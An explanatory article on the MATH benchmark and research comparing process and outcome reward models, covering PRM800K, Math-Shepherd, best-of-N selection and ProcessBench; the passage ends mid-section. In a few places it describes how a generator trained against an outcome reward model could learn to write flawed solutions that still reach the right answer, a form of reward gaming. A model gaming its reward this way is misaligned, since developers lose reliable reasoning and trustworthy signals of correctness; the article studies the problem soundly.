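# The MATH benchmark in research on process supervision and process reward models

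## The MATH dataset and two ways to supervise a solution

MATH contains 12,500 problems from American high-school mathematics competitions, each with a written solution and a final answer that a computer program can check. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced it to measure how well language models, programs that produce text one fragment (or token) at a time, handle problems that need more than routine calculation. By 2023, researchers were training models to judge solutions as well as write them, and MATH became the main dataset for testing what these judging models, called reward models, should learn from.

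Outcome supervision gives a model feedback during training on the result of a whole solution, usually on whether the final answer is right. Process supervision gives it feedback on each step. The choice interests researchers in AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their developers intend, because a model that learns only from results may learn to reach them in ways nobody wanted. In mathematics, people can check the answer and the steps separately.

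### What the dataset contains

The problems in MATH come from contests such as the AMC 10, the AMC 12 and the AIME. Hendrycks and colleagues split them into 7,500 for training and 5,000 for testing. The seven subjects are prealgebra, algebra, intermediate algebra, geometry, precalculus, number theory, and counting and probability. Each problem has a difficulty level from 1 to 5, with AIME problems at level 5. Diagrams are written as code in a graphics language, so a model that reads only text can attempt the geometry problems.

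Every written solution puts its final answer inside a typesetting command that draws a box. To grade a model, a program finds the box in the model's output and compares the contents with the reference answer. This comparison is reliable mostly because answers follow formatting rules, such as writing probabilities as simplified fractions and polynomials in decreasing order of degree. The program also ignores spaces and treats 0.5 and 1/2 as the same number.

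The problems are hard for both people and language models. Hendrycks and colleagues gave six university students an hour to solve 20 of them without a calculator. A student who disliked mathematics got 8 right, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 18. The language models of 2021 scored between 3.0% and 6.9% on the test set. The best of them, a version of GPT-2, fell to 5.3% when asked to write out a solution before answering, perhaps because an early mistake made the later steps wrong.

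Several of these features make MATH suitable for comparing the two kinds of supervision. Outcome labels require no new annotation, since the reference answers already exist and a program does the checking, but step labels are expensive. The difference is clearest on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems that Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues released with *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021). In *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yu, Gao and Wang (2023) sampled 100 solutions to each of its 7,473 training problems. Outcome supervision needed one reference answer per problem, or 7,473 annotations, while process supervision needed about 2.6 million. The written solutions in MATH do not remove the need for step labels, because each shows one route to the answer and a model may take another.

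MATH solutions are also long. GSM8K problems take between 2 and 8 steps. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), the OpenAI study that made MATH central to this research, includes a model's solution to one trigonometry problem that runs to about 25 lines. Any of those lines could contain an error, and a single label on the final answer doesn't show which one does.

Finally, the models of 2023 still failed often on MATH, which matters because a reward model can be useful only when there are both right and wrong solutions to tell apart. *MATH-SHEPHERD* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports MATH scores of 19.2% and 28.6% for two open models with 7 billion parameters, after fine-tuning on mathematics and with one attempt per problem.

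### One problem, three solutions

Lightman and colleagues illustrate their labelling with a short algebra problem. A fraction's denominator is 7 less than 3 times its numerator, and the fraction equals 2/5. What is the numerator? The answer is 14, since 3 × 14 − 7 = 35 and 14/35 = 2/5. The table shows three solutions a model might write, with the labels each would receive (1 for correct, 0 for wrong).

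| | Correct solution | Solution with a wrong step | False positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | Let the numerator be x. | Let the numerator be x. | Let the numerator be x. |
| Step 2 | The denominator is 3x − 7. | The denominator is 3x − 7. | The denominator is 3x + 7. |
| Step 3 | x/(3x − 7) = 2/5 | x/(3x − 7) = 2/5 | x/(3x + 7) = 2/5 |
| Step 4 | 5x = 6x − 14 | 5x = 6x − 7 | 5x = 6x + 14 |
| Step 5 | x = 14 | x = 7 | x = 14 |
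| Outcome label | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Process labels | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 1, 0 |

In the middle column, the model forgets to double the 7 at step 4. Both forms of supervision mark the solution as wrong, but only the process labels locate the error. The process labels end at step 4. Step 5 follows logically from the faulty equation before it, so it is unclear whether to call it correct, and *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025) gives this difficulty as the reason for labelling nothing past the first wrong step. Lightman and colleagues also wanted to keep the comparison with outcome supervision simple. When labelling stops at the first mistake, both methods give the same information about a correct solution, and process supervision adds only the position of that mistake in an incorrect one.

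The right-hand column is a false positive, a solution that reaches the right final answer through wrong reasoning. It has a sign error at step 2 and another at step 5, where the equation actually gives x = −14, and the two errors cancel. Outcome supervision gives this solution the same label as the correct one.

False positives occur on MATH. Hendrycks and colleagues show GPT-2 deriving a correct minimum of 8 from a string of invalid inequalities. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that had to find the whole-number part of ∛4 + ∛2 + 1. The model calculated the sum as about 3.318 instead of about 3.847, but still answered correctly because the whole-number part of both is 3. The study's human reviewers also counted solutions that skip essential steps, so its category is slightly broader than outright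 error.

### How the two reward models learn

The generator is the language model that writes the solutions. An outcome reward model (ORM) learns from outcome labels to score whole solutions. A process reward model (PRM) learns from step labels to score each step.

Cobbe and colleagues set the pattern for training an ORM. They fine-tuned a generator on the training problems for two passes, sampled 100 solutions to each problem, labelled each solution by its final answer, and trained a second model to predict the labels. Training a PRM requires the same kind of sampled solutions, but a person or an automatic method must label the steps.

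The usual training objective for both is cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the predicted probability moves away from the label. Write *y* for the label of a solution and *r* for the score the ORM gives it, between 0 and 1. The ORM's loss on that solution is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORM}} = -\big[\,y \log r + (1-y)\log(1-r)\,\big]$$

For a PRM, each of the *K* labelled steps has its own label and score, and the losses add up:

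$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PRM}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{K}\big[\,y_i \log r_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-r_i)\,\big]$$

Suppose an untrained ORM gives the false positive in the table a score of 0.9, and an untrained PRM gives step 2 of that solution the same score. The outcome label is 1, so the ORM's loss is only 0.11, and training slightly raises its score for this faulty solution. The label for step 2 is 0, so the PRM's loss on that step is 2.30, and training sharply lowers the step's score.

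The Math-Shepherd researchers print both formulas without the minus signs, and a model trained to minimise those versions would learn to score correct steps near zero. This is presumably a typo, since their trained models work. *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* and *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025) both include the minus sign in the PRM loss and divide by the number of steps. The exact form of the penalty seems to matter less than the sign. Cobbe and colleagues used squared error for their verifier and found that cross-entropy made a negligible difference. Lightman and colleagues let their PRM predict three classes (positive, negative, and neutral for ambiguous steps), while the Math-Shepherd researchers found little difference between three classes and two.

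An ORM and a PRM are trained on different labels, so their scores mean different things partway through a solution. An ORM is usually trained to predict the final outcome after every token. Many sampled solutions share the same opening but end in different answers, and Yu and colleagues show that the best possible prediction for an opening is the share of those solutions that reach the right answer. If 9 in 10 solutions that begin with steps 1 to 3 of the correct column end at 14, an ideal ORM scores that opening 0.9, even though nothing in it is wrong. A PRM with ideal step labels would score each of the three steps at 1, because it judges the steps already written rather than predicting the final outcome.

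Not all papers keep this distinction. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) notes that some also use "PRM" for a model that predicts success from a partial solution.

### Choosing among sampled solutions

The standard test of a reward model on MATH is best-of-N. The generator writes *N* solutions to a problem, the reward model scores them, and a program checks the final answer of the highest-scoring one. The usual baseline is majority voting, which picks the most common final answer among the samples and needs no reward model. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) introduced this method as self-consistency, on the reasoning that different correct routes tend to reach the same answer.

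Suppose a generator writes five solutions to the fraction problem, with final answers 14, 14, 7, 7 and 7, and a reward model scores them 0.8, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Majority voting returns 7 because it is the most common answer, while best-of-5 returns 14 because the highest-scoring solution gives that answer. A hybrid that adds up the scores for each answer also returns 14, which totals 1.2 compared with 0.6 for 7.

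Best-of-*N* can thus select a correct answer that most samples miss, but it fails if the reward model scores a wrong solution higher. A larger *N* makes it more likely that the samples include such a solution. On GSM8K, Cobbe and colleagues found that accuracy with their smaller verifier rose up to about 400 samples per problem and then started to fall.

Best-of-N on MATH also relies on an answer checker, so it counts a false positive, a selected solution with the right final answer but flawed reasoning, as a success. Wang, Yang and colleagues compared automatic grading with human reading as *N* grew. Both accuracies generally rose, but the gap between them persisted, so drawing more samples did not eliminate false positives.

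A PRM scores each step, but best-of-N needs a single score for each solution. Lightman and colleagues multiply the step scores to get the PRM's estimate of the probability that every step is correct. Math-Shepherd uses the lowest step score instead. It credits this rule to Lightman and colleagues, who tested it but used the product for their main results.

The two rules can rank solutions differently. A five-step solution that scores 0.95 on every step has a product of 0.77 and a minimum of 0.95, while a twenty-step solution that scores 0.97 on every step has a product of 0.54 and a minimum of 0.97. The shorter solution therefore ranks higher under the product rule but lower under the minimum rule.

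Multiplying step scores is fair to longer solutions if each score is an accurate probability that the step is correct given the steps before it, since twenty small risks do add up to a large one. But if a PRM gives 0.97 to steps that are certainly right, the product penalizes a solution for its length. Lightman and colleagues acknowledge a slight bias of this kind, and *StrictPRMBench* (2026), a benchmark of rules for combining step scores, treats the length bias of plain products as established in sequence scoring. The bias hardly mattered in OpenAI's experiment. On MATH-500, the 500 test problems that Lightman and colleagues held out, the product got 78.2% and the minimum 77.6%, a difference of three problems. When they counted neutral steps as wrong, the minimum came out ahead, 77.8% to 77.4%.

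Taking the product or minimum of the step scores makes little sense for a PRM whose scores are forecasts, such as one trained on Monte Carlo step labels, which record how often continuations sampled from a step reach the right answer. Each score already accounts for the rest of the solution, so multiplying them counts the same prospects repeatedly. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) recommends using only the last step's score for such models, and reports that this clearly beat both the product and the minimum across several PRMs.

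### Training a reward model and training a generator

Discussions of process supervision often confuse training a reward model with using that reward model to train a generator. Lightman and colleagues use "outcome" and "process" to refer to the supervision of the reward model. They kept one fixed generator at each model scale and did no reinforcement learning, the kind of training that adjusts a model towards outputs with higher rewards. They did fine-tune the generator on MATH solutions filtered by final answer, but only to teach it a line-by-line format. OpenAI's announcement, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), obscures this by describing a model that reached a new state of the art "by rewarding each correct step of reasoning", which sounds as if the generator had received those rewards.

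Other groups have studied both questions, but in separate experiments. The Math-Shepherd researchers first used their PRM to pick among finished solutions. They then used it in reinforcement learning, where the PRM gave a reward after every step and the ORM gave one only at the end. The two choices can also be combined. In an earlier study on GSM8K, *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) trained some generators on final answers alone and then used a reward model to rank their solutions.

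A reward model that works well for best-of-N selection may not work well for reinforcement learning, and the reverse is also true. Best-of-N leaves the generator unchanged, so an error in the reward model does harm only if one of the *N* samples happens to trigger it. Reinforcement learning changes the generator to produce solutions that score higher. An ORM that accepts solutions like the false positive in the table will sometimes pick one out of a batch, but if it also supplies the rewards in training, the generator may learn to write more of them.

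## PRM800K and OpenAI's comparison on MATH

OpenAI based its comparison on PRM800K, a dataset in which people labeled about 800,000 individual steps in model-written solutions to MATH problems. Lightman and colleagues trained a PRM on these labels and an ORM on final answers, then tested both by best-of-N selection. The PRM performed clearly better, but the two models were trained on very different sets of solutions, so the researchers ran a second experiment with smaller models in which only the labels differed.

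### How people labelled the steps

Labellers marked every step of each solution as positive, negative or neutral. They could see the correct final answer, which sometimes cleared up their own misunderstandings, but not MATH's written solution, which might have biased them towards one approach.

Lightman and colleagues define "neutral" in two ways. In their main text, it marks an ambiguous step, which may be subtly misleading, or a poor suggestion that is still technically valid. In their appendix on labelling instructions, a neutral step is correct, reasonable and easy to verify but, unlike a positive step, makes no progress towards the solution.

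The one annotated example in OpenAI's *PRM800K* repository fits the second definition better. The problem asks for the greatest common factor of 20! and 200,000, which is 40,000. The model's first step restates the goal, and its second proposes factoring both numbers. The labeller marked both as neutral; according to a comment in the file, the first is not incorrect but makes no progress. The third step claims that 200,000 = 2⁵ × 10⁴, but that product is 320,000, and the labeller marked the step negative. Labelling of the solution stopped there, leaving its remaining 13 steps unlabelled. The labeller also rated four alternative versions of the third step, and the whole task took 4 minutes and 38 seconds. The ambiguity over "neutral" probably matters little for the main result, since counting neutral steps as wrong changed the PRM's score by less than one percentage point.

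OpenAI collected the data in two phases. In phase 1, labellers rated several candidate next steps at each point, and could write their own if all the candidates were wrong. This was slow, the candidates were often repetitive, and some solutions contained long runs of neutral steps. Phase 1 supplied only about 5% of the final dataset. In phase 2, the generator produced whole solutions in advance, and labellers stopped at the first step they rated negative.

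Every labeller first had to answer 30 screening questions. In phase 2, the researchers also mixed in solutions they had already labelled themselves, to check whether labellers agreed with them. In total, the researchers collected 1,085,590 step labels on 101,599 solutions. After they removed the quality-control labels and the tasks labellers could not complete, about 800,000 labels remained, on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

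### Choosing which solutions to label

A reward model learns little from labels on obvious mistakes, so in phase 2 the researchers looked for "convincing wrong-answer" solutions, which their best PRM so far rated highly despite a wrong final answer. Each of these solutions must contain at least one wrong step that the PRM missed. They repeated this over ten rounds, retraining the PRM after each one. Choosing examples by how much a model is likely to learn from them is called active learning.

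This skewed the dataset heavily toward solutions with wrong answers. About 85% of the solutions in phase 1 reached the right answer, compared with about 13% in phase 2. Most individual steps were still correct, since a wrong solution usually contains several correct steps before its first error.

The labels in PRM800K are process supervision, but the researchers also used an automatic check of final answers to help choose which solutions to label. In a field without checkable answers, they would have needed another way to find wrong solutions that the PRM scored highly. The check is imperfect even on MATH, because OpenAI's grading program is conservative by design and sometimes rejects correct answers. A few "wrong-answer" solutions were therefore probably right.

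### How MATH-500 came about

As the project grew, labellers had to judge many solutions to the same problems, and the researchers worried that the PRM would overfit to MATH's 7,500 training problems. So they moved 4,500 of the 5,000 test problems into the training set and kept the other 500, chosen uniformly at random, for testing. They called these 500 a representative subset. The name MATH-500 came later, according to systems-analysis.ru's *MATH-500*.

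The same split applies to any model trained on PRM800K, including many later PRMs. Testing one of these models on the full MATH test set would include thousands of problems from its training data.

### The large-scale comparison

For the main test, Lightman and colleagues started with the base version of GPT-4, which had learned only to predict the next token. They trained it further on MathMix, a dataset of about 1.5 billion tokens of mathematical text, and then fine-tuned the generator and both reward models from it. The generator wrote up to 1,860 solutions to each problem in MATH-500.

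The PRM's top choice had the right final answer on 78.2% of problems, compared with 72.4% for the ORM and 69.6% for majority voting. The PRM led at every *N*, and its lead grew as *N* increased. On the easiest fifth of the problems, the ORM's accuracy fell slightly with more samples, presumably because a larger pool contained more wrong solutions that it could score above the correct ones.

The PRM's lead over the ORM is 29 problems out of 500. If the two scores came from independent samples, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.7 percentage points, so a gap of 5.8 points is unlikely to be chance. The ORM's lead over majority voting is 14 problems, or about one standard error, and could easily be chance.

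This result cannot show how much of the PRM's lead comes from step labels, because the two models were also trained on different solutions. The PRM was trained on PRM800K, which is heavily biased towards convincing wrong solutions, while the ORM was trained on 100 ordinary samples per problem, none of them in PRM800K. The ORM's training set had more than ten times as many solutions, but not ten times as many labels, since each solution gave the PRM about 11 labels and the ORM only one. Training the ORM on PRM800K alone would have been unfair in a different way, because so few of those solutions end in the right answer. The researchers tried adding ordinary samples to the PRM800K solutions, but this did not improve the ORM. The comparison is therefore between their best attempts with each kind of supervision, including the choice of training data.

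### A comparison in which only the labels differ

A controlled experiment with human labellers would have cost too much, so Lightman and colleagues used their large PRM in place of people. It labelled solutions for training much smaller reward models, whose base models had used roughly 200 times less pretraining compute than GPT-4. A small generator wrote between 1 and 200 solutions per problem, and the researchers labelled the same solutions in three ways:

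- **Process labels from the large PRM.** The small PRM receives a label for every step up to the first wrong one.
- **Outcome labels from the large PRM.** A small ORM learns that a solution is correct only if the large PRM accepts every step.
- **Outcome labels from the final answer.** Another small ORM learns that a solution is correct if its final answer matches the reference.

The researchers labelled a step as negative if the large PRM assigned it more than a 20% probability of being negative, so even a step with a 75% probability of being acceptable was labelled negative. They describe the threshold as arbitrary, but set it low because the large PRM was slightly biased towards positive labels.

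The table shows the three methods applied to the previous section's solutions to the fraction problem, assuming that the large PRM classifies every step correctly.

| | Process labels from the large PRM | Outcome label from the large PRM | Outcome label from the final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct solution | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Solution with a wrong step | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| False positive | 1, 0 | 0 | 1 |

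In best-of-500 selection, the small PRM beat both ORMs at every training set size. The ORM trained on labels from the large PRM came second, noticeably ahead of the ORM trained on final answers. Lightman and colleagues attribute the gap between the two ORMs to the large PRM's ability to reject false positives, which are solutions that reach the correct answer through faulty reasoning.

It is debatable which ORM is the fair baseline. Lightman and colleagues prefer the one trained on labels from the large PRM. They argue that MATH has unusually many false positives, so the final-answer check makes outcome supervision look worse than it would elsewhere, but they leave the choice to readers. The argument for the ORM trained on final-answer checks is that developers can build it cheaply, whereas the large PRM's outcome labels required first collecting hundreds of thousands of step labels.

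I think the two baselines answer different questions.

The comparison with the ORM trained on the large PRM's outcome labels isolates the value of knowing where the first error is, because the large PRM supplies both sets of labels. The comparison with the ORM trained on final-answer labels measures the practical gain over the labels that are cheapest to collect. The PRM's win over this second ORM is striking because best-of-N scores a solution by whether its final answer is correct, which is what that ORM was trained to predict.

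A caveat to both comparisons is that the labels came from a much stronger model, and process labels convey more of that model's judgement than a single outcome label does. Human process labels would also convey more of the labeller's judgement, but they would contain different mistakes.

### How much active learning helped

The researchers used the same setup to test their selection strategy. They trained a small selector PRM on one solution per problem, then used it to score 1,000 more for each problem. In each training set, 80% of the solutions were the highest-rated ones with wrong answers, and 20% were the highest-rated of the rest, right or wrong. The large PRM then labelled all the selected solutions.

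Lightman and colleagues compare the slopes of the fitted lines and estimate that active learning was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as labelling solutions at random. Performance with the largest training set was slightly below the trend. That set used 200 of the 1,000 available solutions per problem, which limited how selective active learning could be.

OpenAI also tried retraining the selector during data collection, as it had done when building PRM800K. The retraining was unstable for reasons the researchers could not diagnose, and the resulting reward models were no better. The 2.6-fold estimate supports choosing convincing wrong answers to label, but there is no evidence that the repeated retraining in phase 2 helped.

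### Results on fresh exams

To see whether the PRM's advantage extended beyond MATH, the researchers tested the large models on recent AP exams and AMC contests. The generator wrote 100 solutions to each question.

| Exam | Questions | PRM | ORM | Majority voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 86.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 80.0% | 68.9% | 71.7% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 86.7% | 77.8% | 82.2% |
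| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 53.2% | 49.1% | 32.8% |
| Total | 234 | 72.9% | 63.8% | 61.3% |

The text of the paper gives the number of questions as 224, while the table gives 234. The larger number is probably right, because weighting the four exams by the table's counts reproduces the totals for the PRM and majority voting. (The same calculation gives 63.5% for the ORM, so the table may contain another small error.)

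The PRM scored highest on every exam, but its lead over the ORM was only about 4 points on the AMC, the exam most like MATH. The lead was much larger on the three AP exams, and on each of them the ORM did worse than majority voting. This suggests that the PRM generalized better to unfamiliar kinds of questions, although each exam has few questions and the comparison involves only one pair of reward models.

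### Is learning from outcomes inherently harder?

Lightman and colleagues attribute the PRM's advantage to credit assignment, the problem of working out which part of a sequence caused its result. When a final answer is labeled wrong, an ORM has to infer where the solution failed. On hard problems, where most solutions contain an error, labeling another solution wrong adds little information. Step labels identify the first error and confirm that everything before it was correct.

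This explanation fits the controlled experiment, in which the PRM beat an ORM trained on labels from the same judge. But it leaves open whether outcome labels contain too little information or whether the usual training methods make poor use of it. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) argues for the second possibility. It proves that, under certain conditions, outcome supervision needs at most polynomially more data than process supervision as solutions get longer.

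Their method fits a reward to every step so that the step rewards in each solution add up to its observed outcome. The theorem then bounds the error when these learned rewards are used to evaluate a policy π, meaning a way of choosing steps. With probability at least 1 − δ,

$$|J_{\hat r}(\pi)-J(\pi)| \lesssim H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\mathsf{sa}}(\pi,\pi_{\text{off}})\,\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{|\mathcal D_O|}}$$

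Here *J*(π) is the policy's true expected reward, and the other *J* is its estimate from the learned rewards. *H* is the number of steps, |𝒟_O| is the number of solutions with outcome labels, and |ℛ| is the number of candidate reward functions. The coverage term *C*_sa is the largest factor by which π is more likely than the data-collecting policy π_off to reach any one state and take any one action there.

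The theorem assumes that the data are fixed in advance and consist of independent samples from one policy, that the true reward function is among the candidates, and that the outcome equals the sum of the step rewards. The bound is useful only if the coverage term is reasonably small.

The proof works because many different histories can lead to the same state. If the learned rewards are badly wrong on some of those histories, what happens afterwards cannot reliably cancel the errors, because it depends only on the state, so the errors show up in the totals. In ordinary language-model training, however, the state is all the text so far, and only one history leads to it. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that in this token-level setting their coverage condition essentially reduces to coverage of whole trajectories, the much stronger requirement the theorem was meant to avoid.

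The assumption about sums also fits mathematics awkwardly. A proof is valid only if every step is valid, so correctness behaves like a product. Assigning the entire reward to the last step would still satisfy the assumption, but those step rewards would not locate any errors. More generally, the theorem bounds the error in expected totals and does not guarantee that each step's score is right.

Even where the theorem applies, a polynomial difference can be large in practice. For a fixed error, the bound allows the amount of data to grow with the cube of the number of steps, a factor of 8,000 for a 20-step solution. This is a worst-case guarantee and the actual increase may be far smaller, but a result like OpenAI's, with at most 200 solutions per problem, does not contradict the theorem.

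*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) extends the near-equivalence to learners that collect their own data, again under a coverage condition. It also shows that the near-equivalence can fail even when solutions are short. In one family of two-step problems, the number of attempts needed grows exponentially with the number of reward parameters when learning from outcomes, but only polynomially when learning from step rewards.

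In *The Critical Horizon*, Emadi (2026) models the information that an outcome carries about an earlier step as shrinking by a constant factor with each step in between. With a factor of 0.85, which he uses in a manufacturing example, only about 4% of the signal remains after 20 steps. Emadi says the equivalence proved by Jia and colleagues does not apply to his setting because the coverage term there grows exponentially with length.

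*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a result more favourable to outcome supervision. It concerns models that write out their reasoning before judging a solution. If such a model predicts outcomes accurately, and outcomes depend closely on whether the steps are correct, its written reasoning must contain information about the steps. The argument is weaker on MATH because false positives, solutions that reach the right answer through incorrect steps, reduce that dependence.

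Together, these results make credit assignment a plausible explanation for the PRM's advantage, but they don't show that outcome labels lack the necessary information. Lightman and colleagues compared how well the reward models selected solutions, and did not directly test whether the ORM failed because it could not locate errors.

### Limits of the experiments

The researchers suggest that process supervision has a "negative alignment tax", making models both safer and more capable. This goes beyond what they tested, because they kept the generator fixed and did not train it with reinforcement learning. Their results also appear to conflict with those of Uesato and colleagues, who found that process and outcome supervision led to similar final accuracy on GSM8K. However, Uesato and colleagues used a weaker base model, less human feedback and easier problems.

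Some MATH problems probably appeared in the models' pretraining data, since people discuss them online. The researchers removed matching text from MathMix, but could not rule out reworded copies. They expected any contamination to raise all the scores by similar amounts, leaving the comparisons mostly unaffected. The exam results support this, because the exams came out after OpenAI compiled the pretraining data. The PRM also regularly found correct solutions to problems that the generator solved only a few percent of the time, which would be surprising if the generator had memorised the answers.

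## Automatic step labels and tests of error finding

Few research groups could pay people to label hundreds of thousands of steps, so most later PRMs were trained on automatic labels. The usual method is to label a step by whether a model can still reach the right answer from it. PRMs trained this way rank solutions fairly well on MATH, but they did poorly when researchers directly tested whether they could locate errors.

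### How Math-Shepherd labels a step

The Math-Shepherd researchers define the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. To estimate it, they cut a solution off after the step and have a second model, the completer, write *N* continuations from that point. A program compares the final answers of the continuations, *a*₁ to *a*_N, with the reference answer *a*\*. The step then gets either a hard label or a soft one:

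$$y^{\text{hard}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a_j = a^* \text{ for at least one } j \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad\qquad y^{\text{soft}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[a_j = a^*]$$

The hard label is 1 if any continuation succeeds, and the soft label is the share of continuations that succeed. Both are called Monte Carlo step labels because they estimate a probability by random sampling.

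The answer to the earlier fraction problem is 14, and the solution with a wrong step writes 5x = 6x − 7 instead of 5x = 6x − 14. With *N* = 8, six continuations of that solution might reach x = 7, while the other two check that result, see that 7/14 is not 2/5, redo the multiplication and reach 14. If the correct solution is cut after its third step, a weaker completer might forget to double the 7 every time.

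| Step | Actually correct? | Continuations reaching 14 | Hard label | Soft label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5x = 6x − 7 | No | 2 of 8 | 1 | 0.25 |
| x/(3x − 7) = 2/5 | Yes | 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 |

Both hard labels are wrong. A Monte Carlo label estimates how likely a particular completer is to succeed from a given point, not whether the step is correct. The completer can succeed after a mistake even without correcting it, because a second error can cancel the first, as in the earlier false positive.

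Drawing more continuations makes the hard label more likely to mark a wrong step as correct. If a completer recovers from a wrong step a quarter of the time, the chance of this error is 1 − 0.75^N, or 68% with four continuations and 90% with eight. More continuations also make the hard label less likely to reject a correct step from which the completer rarely reaches the right answer, so changing *N* trades one kind of mistake for the other. The soft label becomes more stable as *N* grows, but it converges to the completer's success rate rather than showing whether the step is correct.

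For MATH, the researchers labelled about 270,000 solutions this way, using LLemma-7B, an open mathematics model, as the completer and eight continuations per step. They trained on hard labels because these fit ordinary language-model training, and saw no substantial difference with soft labels. The method needs no labellers, but it takes a lot of computing, since a ten-step solution requires 80 continuations. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reduces the computing needed with OmegaPRM, which finds the first error by binary search. OmegaPRM tests the midpoint of a solution, then repeats the test on whichever half should contain the error.

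### How often the labels are wrong

Math-Shepherd reports that its hard labels were 86% accurate, but this figure may not hold for its training set. It was measured on 160 steps, all from GSM8K, using a 70-billion-parameter completer and four continuations per step (*N* = 4). The training labels came from the much smaller LLemma-7B, and many were for harder MATH problems. Accuracy fell when *N* rose above four, as expected from the arithmetic above. Completers also did much worse when their training data left out the questions they were labelling, so some of the accuracy probably came from having seen the problems.

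*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) later reported lower figures on harder material. It compared Monte Carlo hard labels with the human labels in a test subset of PRM800K. Across seven completers, the two agreed on only 61% to 67% of steps. The largest completer, with 32 billion parameters, did slightly worse than the smallest, with 1.5 billion. This may be because a stronger completer fails less often from correct steps but also reaches the right answer after more of the wrong ones. Agreement may be higher on ordinary solutions, because OpenAI deliberately filled PRM800K with convincing mistakes.

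### Ranking solutions on MATH-500

Noisy labels can still train a useful ranker. Math-Shepherd sampled 256 solutions per MATH-500 problem from three open models and compared ways of choosing among them.

| Generator | Majority voting | ORM | Math-Shepherd PRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-70B | 39.4% | 40.4% | 44.5% |
| LLemma-34B | 44.2% | 43.7% | 46.0% |
| DeepSeek-67B | 45.4% | 45.3% | 47.0% |

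The PRM scored highest with every generator. Its lead over the ORM was 4.1 points for LLaMA2-70B and about 2 points, or roughly ten problems out of 500, for the other two generators. In one respect the comparison is cleaner than OpenAI's large-scale one, because both training sets came from the same pool of sampled solutions.

All the information in Math-Shepherd's step labels comes from checking final answers, and nobody judged whether a step was valid. The PRM benefits from many more of these checks than the ORM does, and from having them attached to particular steps. The result is therefore evidence that outcome information is more useful when spread across the steps of a solution, but it provides little evidence about the value of human judgements of steps.

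### ProcessBench

Best-of-*N* checks only the final answer of the chosen solution, so it cannot show whether a PRM finds errors. *PROCESSBENCH* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests this directly. It contains 3,400 solutions from twelve open models: 400 to GSM8K problems and 1,000 each to problems from MATH and two olympiad-level collections, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. The model being tested reads a solution divided into steps and must identify the first wrong step or report that there is none.

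Annotators with doctoral-level expertise in mathematics marked the errors. Three examined each solution, and up to two more joined if the first three disagreed. The researchers kept a solution only when three annotators agreed, and discarded about 30% of the solutions.

The score combines two accuracies. One is the share of flawed solutions in which the model finds the exact step, and the other is the share of correct solutions that it passes. The F1 score is their harmonic mean:

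$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times A_{\text{flawed}} \times A_{\text{correct}}}{A_{\text{flawed}} + A_{\text{correct}}}$$

A PRM that Zheng and colleagues trained on PRM800K scored 48.0% on flawed MATH solutions and 90.1% on correct ones. Its F1, the harmonic mean of the two scores, was 62.6, whereas their ordinary average would be about 69. F1 is closer to the lower score, and a model that never reports an error gets an F1 of zero.

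The annotations also measure trace error, the share of solutions with right final answers that contain at least one wrong step. Half of the solutions in each subset reach the right answer. Trace error was 3.5% on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH. The solutions came from a mixture of 2024 models, and the annotators counted missing justifications as errors as well as false statements. Even so, about half of the solutions that passed a final-answer check on the hardest problems contained flawed reasoning.

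Zheng and colleagues tested PRMs alongside critic models, which are general language models prompted to check a solution step by step. These were the results on the MATH subset in 2024:

| Model | Type | Flawed solutions | Correct solutions | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd | PRM, Monte Carlo labels | 18.0% | 82.0% | 29.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on PRM800K | PRM, human labels | 48.0% | 90.1% | 62.6 |
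| GPT-4o | Critic model | 54.4% | 76.6% | 63.6 |
| o1-mini | Critic model | 83.5% | 95.1% | 88.9 |

Math-Shepherd missed or misplaced more than four in five errors. Its older base model explains only a small part of this. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* reports that training the same Qwen base model on Math-Shepherd's data raised the F1 on MATH only to 31.6. Prior exposure to the test problems did not help the PRM800K model, because Zheng and colleagues removed them from its training data.

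The best critic model did much better than any of the PRMs. A critic model can work through the mathematics in writing before giving its verdict, while the PRMs in this comparison score each step immediately. o1-mini, an OpenAI model trained for extended reasoning, stood to benefit most from this. Prompting alone did not make every model a good critic, as several small general models scored below 20.

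### Why the better ranker found fewer errors

*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models*, from the Alibaba team that built ProcessBench, compares sources of labels by training the same 7-billion-parameter model on each. In the table, best-of-8 is the average accuracy over seven benchmarks, and the F1 score is the average over the four parts of ProcessBench.

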